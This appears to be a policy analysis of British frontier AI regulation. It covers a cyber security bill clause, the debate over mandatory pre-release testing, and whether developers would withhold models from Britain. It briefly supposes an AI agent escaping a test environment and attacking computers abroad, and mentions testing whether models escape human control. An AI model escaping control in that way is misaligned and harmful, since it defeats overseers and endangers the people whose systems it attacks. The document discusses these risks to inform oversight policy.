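In June 2026 a peer complained that the government was passing cyber security legislation for every sector but hesitating to do the same for AI safety (Parallel Parliament, 2026). By October the government had begun to use that legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, for AI. The bill updates the rules that require operators of essential services, such as energy and healthcare, to protect their computer systems. An amendment tabled on 19 October would help the government learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*.

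The clause could reach much further than that suggests. Smith, who opposes it, explains that if an energy company or a data centre uses an AI model, the bill could cover both the model and its developer as critical suppliers. This could also apply to a product built on an open-weight model. Ministers could then make even a foreign developer test its models, with sanctions if it refused.

Like the critical third parties regime in finance, the clause reaches a foreign company through the British services that rely on it. This is practical, but it makes the developer's duties depend on who its customers are. A model that runs part of the electricity grid could be covered, while an equally capable model might not be if people use it only at home or its developer has not yet released it.

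The bill's subject also limits what the clause can cover. A power to protect essential services from cyber attacks and failures fits the duties on security and incident reporting. It could support tests of whether a model can hack. It could perhaps also support tests of whether a model escapes human control, since the Cabinet Office said in October that it wanted to protect hospitals and utilities from that risk. It is a poor basis for testing whether a chatbot could help someone make a pathogen, because a pathogen threatens patients without affecting the hospital's computers.

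Telecompaper reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry will follow. These will have to settle which developers the rules cover, what tests those developers must run and what counts as an incident. The Cabinet Office has also promised to look at near misses, which would be an advance, because no jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' survey required anyone to report them. Like the power to extend the Online Safety Act to chatbots, though, the clause imposes no duty until ministers write the regulations.

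Leaving the details until later has some merit in a field that changes every few months. But it weakens scrutiny, because companies and MPs cannot easily judge a power whose limits ministers have not yet written, and Parliament can usually accept or reject secondary legislation but not amend it. Smith also objects that the government introduced the clause at the last substantive stage for amendments, with 26 October likely to be the only real chance to debate it. That complaint is fair even if the powers are needed.

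### Why Reynolds opposes a duty to test

Ministers' statements over the autumn were hard to reconcile. In October, *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reported that the government was struggling to agree on how far its rules should go. That month the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament that the country could not rely solely on developers to assess their own risks. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, set out four principles for AI (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*): people should be able to control AI at every level, developers should report incidents rapidly, independent experts should check how developers manage risk, and AI should serve the public good.

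On 5 December, Blaise Metreweli, head of the foreign intelligence service MI6, called for developers to let independent researchers examine advanced models before release. According to Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), Metreweli compared this with the checks on aircraft and medicines. The next day, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected a legal requirement for such testing.

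Most of the companies building frontier models are American or Chinese, and Constantin reports Reynolds's view that no single country could pass a law to regulate them. Reynolds argues that if Britain tried, it might lose access to the best models while development continued elsewhere. In an interview reported by Corbett (2026) in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, he said that passing a law would not make the risks go away.

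The loss could make Britain less safe. Attackers in other countries would still have the newest models, or open-weight ones soon afterwards, while British hospitals and banks would be defending themselves with older tools. Burnham told MPs that organisations had reported more AI-assisted cyber attacks to the National Cyber Security Centre in November than in the previous six months combined. AI has helped the government find and fix more than 1,000 potential weaknesses in its own systems.

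Constantin, citing *The Guardian*, reports that officials also fear a new regulator could cause AISI to lose its early access to American models. AISI could then test models only after their public release, and British organisations would lose their advance warning. A law intended to guarantee access could reduce it if developers decided to give the British authorities only what the law required.

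Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, argues for governing deployment instead. This approach suits a country with few frontier developers because it regulates organisations that cannot easily leave. The NHS, for example, would not leave Britain over strict conditions for using AI in hospitals. Without any foreign company's agreement, the government could require a human to approve certain actions, limit what an agent can reach on a hospital's network, and require essential services to keep working when a model fails.

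Britain should do most of this whatever it decides about developers. It would reduce the damage from a faulty model and from some attacks. But it would affect only organisations that follow British rules. A criminal who uses a model to design a virus or break into a bank won't fill in a risk assessment, and the government wouldn't learn what that model could do from the precautions hospitals take.

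Reynolds prefers an international agreement. Britain takes over the G20 presidency for 2027, and Business Quarter reports that it will propose a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety, covering technical standards, transparency and independent verification. Common rules would remove much of the incentive to avoid any one country.

### Can Parliament set the terms of sale?

Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain, Constantin reports. Britain has no authority over a car factory in Japan, but the factory's cars must meet British safety standards before anyone can sell them in Britain. A law could similarly bar companies from selling a frontier model in Britain until independent testers have examined it.

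This rebuts the claim that Britain has nobody to regulate, but Britain could still lose access, because a company can always decline to sell. That decision would depend on what the company earns in Britain and what compliance would cost. Suppose a developer makes £500 million a year in profit from British customers and a British audit costs £1 million, roughly what Brundage and colleagues estimated for a moderately thorough one. The developer would be very unlikely to leave over the fee. It might leave if the law made it reveal trade secrets, or if it thought other countries would copy the law.

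A developer is more likely to delay a model's British release than to leave the British market. If the law required 60 days of testing and the developer gave AISI the model only on the day of its American launch, British customers would wait two months. That would be an annoyance for an accountancy firm but might be dangerous for a team defending a power station. The law could reduce the problem by letting approved defenders use a model during testing, and by starting the testing period before the launch. The developer would have to cooperate on timing, but it would have a commercial reason to do so, because it could not begin British sales until the tests were over.

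Britain could also keep the cost low by asking for what the EU already requires. A developer that has written a safety report for the AI Office could send the same report to British regulators for almost nothing. Incident reporting is a particularly good candidate because it need not delay a release. A requirement unique to Britain, such as a veto over worldwide releases, would give developers a much stronger reason to stay out of Britain.

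Some developers may want rules. Burnham told MPs that he had spoken directly to leading companies, including Anthropic, and had heard from some in the industry that intervention was needed. Their private support makes a boycott less likely, but a company can favour intervention in general and still oppose a particular law that would delay its next model. At the same hearing, Byrne pointed out that Anthropic had recently redacted much of an evaluator's published evidence about its use of AI to keep AI safe. Anthropic may have had good reasons for the redactions, but MPs cannot check without a right of access.

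The American government may be harder to predict than the companies. It was involved in the work that led to AISI's latest tests, so it may already have some influence over what British testers see. If it disliked a British law, it could discourage companies from sharing models early, even if the companies were content to comply. A calculation based only on British sales would omit this risk.

### Have developers withheld models from regulated markets?

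Developers have delayed and withheld products in Europe, so Reynolds's concern has some basis. Smith reports that the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU.

Smith uses these numbers to argue that regulation is already delaying British access, but they support this only modestly. Britain has never had a law requiring tests of frontier models, so such a law cannot have caused the delays to 7 per cent of releases there. Data protection rules may explain some of the delays, and some companies may launch at home first. Delays affected four more releases in every hundred in the EU than in Britain. Even if EU regulation caused that whole difference, 89 per cent of releases reached the EU without a delay.

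The figures could still understate the danger. A percentage of releases counts a minor update and a major new model equally, though missing the major model would matter far more to Britain. It also treats a week's delay the same as a permanent refusal. Most importantly, the Commission could not enforce the EU's duties on developers until August 2026, so earlier releases are weak evidence of how companies will behave once they face large fines. Figures for 2027 that separated the most capable models from the rest would be a much better test of Reynolds's argument.

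Individual cases suggest that other laws have caused many of the delays. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there, added privacy information and an age check, and restored the service about four weeks later. In 2024 Apple withheld its AI features from iPhones in the EU because of the EU's digital competition law, then released them the following spring. Also in 2024, Meta withheld some of its Llama models from the EU, blaming unpredictable regulation after a dispute about using people's posts as training data.

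None of these disputes was about testing for dangerous capabilities. The Italian case also shows that a single country can change how a foreign developer treats its users, though Italy went a month without the product. However, Italy was relying on EU law, and OpenAI may have worried that other member states would do the same. Britain acting alone would have less influence. The EU has about 450 million people and Britain about 69 million, so a company that would accept a rule to keep selling in the EU might not accept it to keep selling in Britain.

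The evidence therefore supports a narrower version of Reynolds's warning. An expensive or unusual British law could delay some models, and the government is right to worry about delays to tools that defenders need. But there is little sign that developers would leave Britain over duties they already have in the EU. The warning also applies to the government's cyber clause, because foreign developers who object to tests ordered by a British regulator may also object to a minister ordering them, particularly when the limits of the minister's power are unclear.

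### What a British law could not reach

A condition of sale would work well for some duties. Britain could require developers that sell here to report serious incidents wherever they happen, and to let AISI test each model before it goes on sale. Developers that failed to comply could lose British income. Some developers also have operations in Britain. Google DeepMind, for example, has its headquarters in London, so a British court could give orders to its managers and staff, even though its parent company is American.

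Stopping an unsafe model is much harder for one country. A British order could end sales in Britain but leave the model running everywhere else. That would be enough to protect British patients from a triage tool that underestimates heart attacks, because the harm happens where people use the tool. But the order might achieve almost nothing against a model that is very good at hacking, because an attacker in another country could still use it against a British company, which would have lost its own access to the model.

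Containment is difficult for the same reason. An agent that escapes from a test in California can attack a computer in Leeds whether or not anyone in Britain has bought the model. British law on computer misuse can apply to attacks from abroad, but the main offence requires a person to intend to gain access and to know that it is unauthorised, and a careless developer might do neither. To examine the test environment before such an accident, a British inspector would need the company's agreement, help from the American authorities, or a condition of sale that the company had accepted.

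Open-weight models are the hardest for one country to regulate. The committee accepts that the developers of most advanced models are outside Britain's reach, and notes that Chinese companies are releasing more and more models that anyone can download. A developer that gives its model away has few British sales to lose. Britain could regulate the cloud companies that host the model and the businesses that build it into products, which would cover much of its legitimate use. But Britain could not recall copies that criminals had already downloaded, so it would depend on the developer's own government to require tests before release.

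Some of the duties therefore need international agreement, as Reynolds says, but Britain would still need its own law. A treaty binds governments, and in Britain it normally creates no duties for companies until Parliament passes a law implementing it. If the G20 agreed a Manchester Compact that required independent testing, Reynolds or a successor would have to go back to Parliament for the power to impose it.
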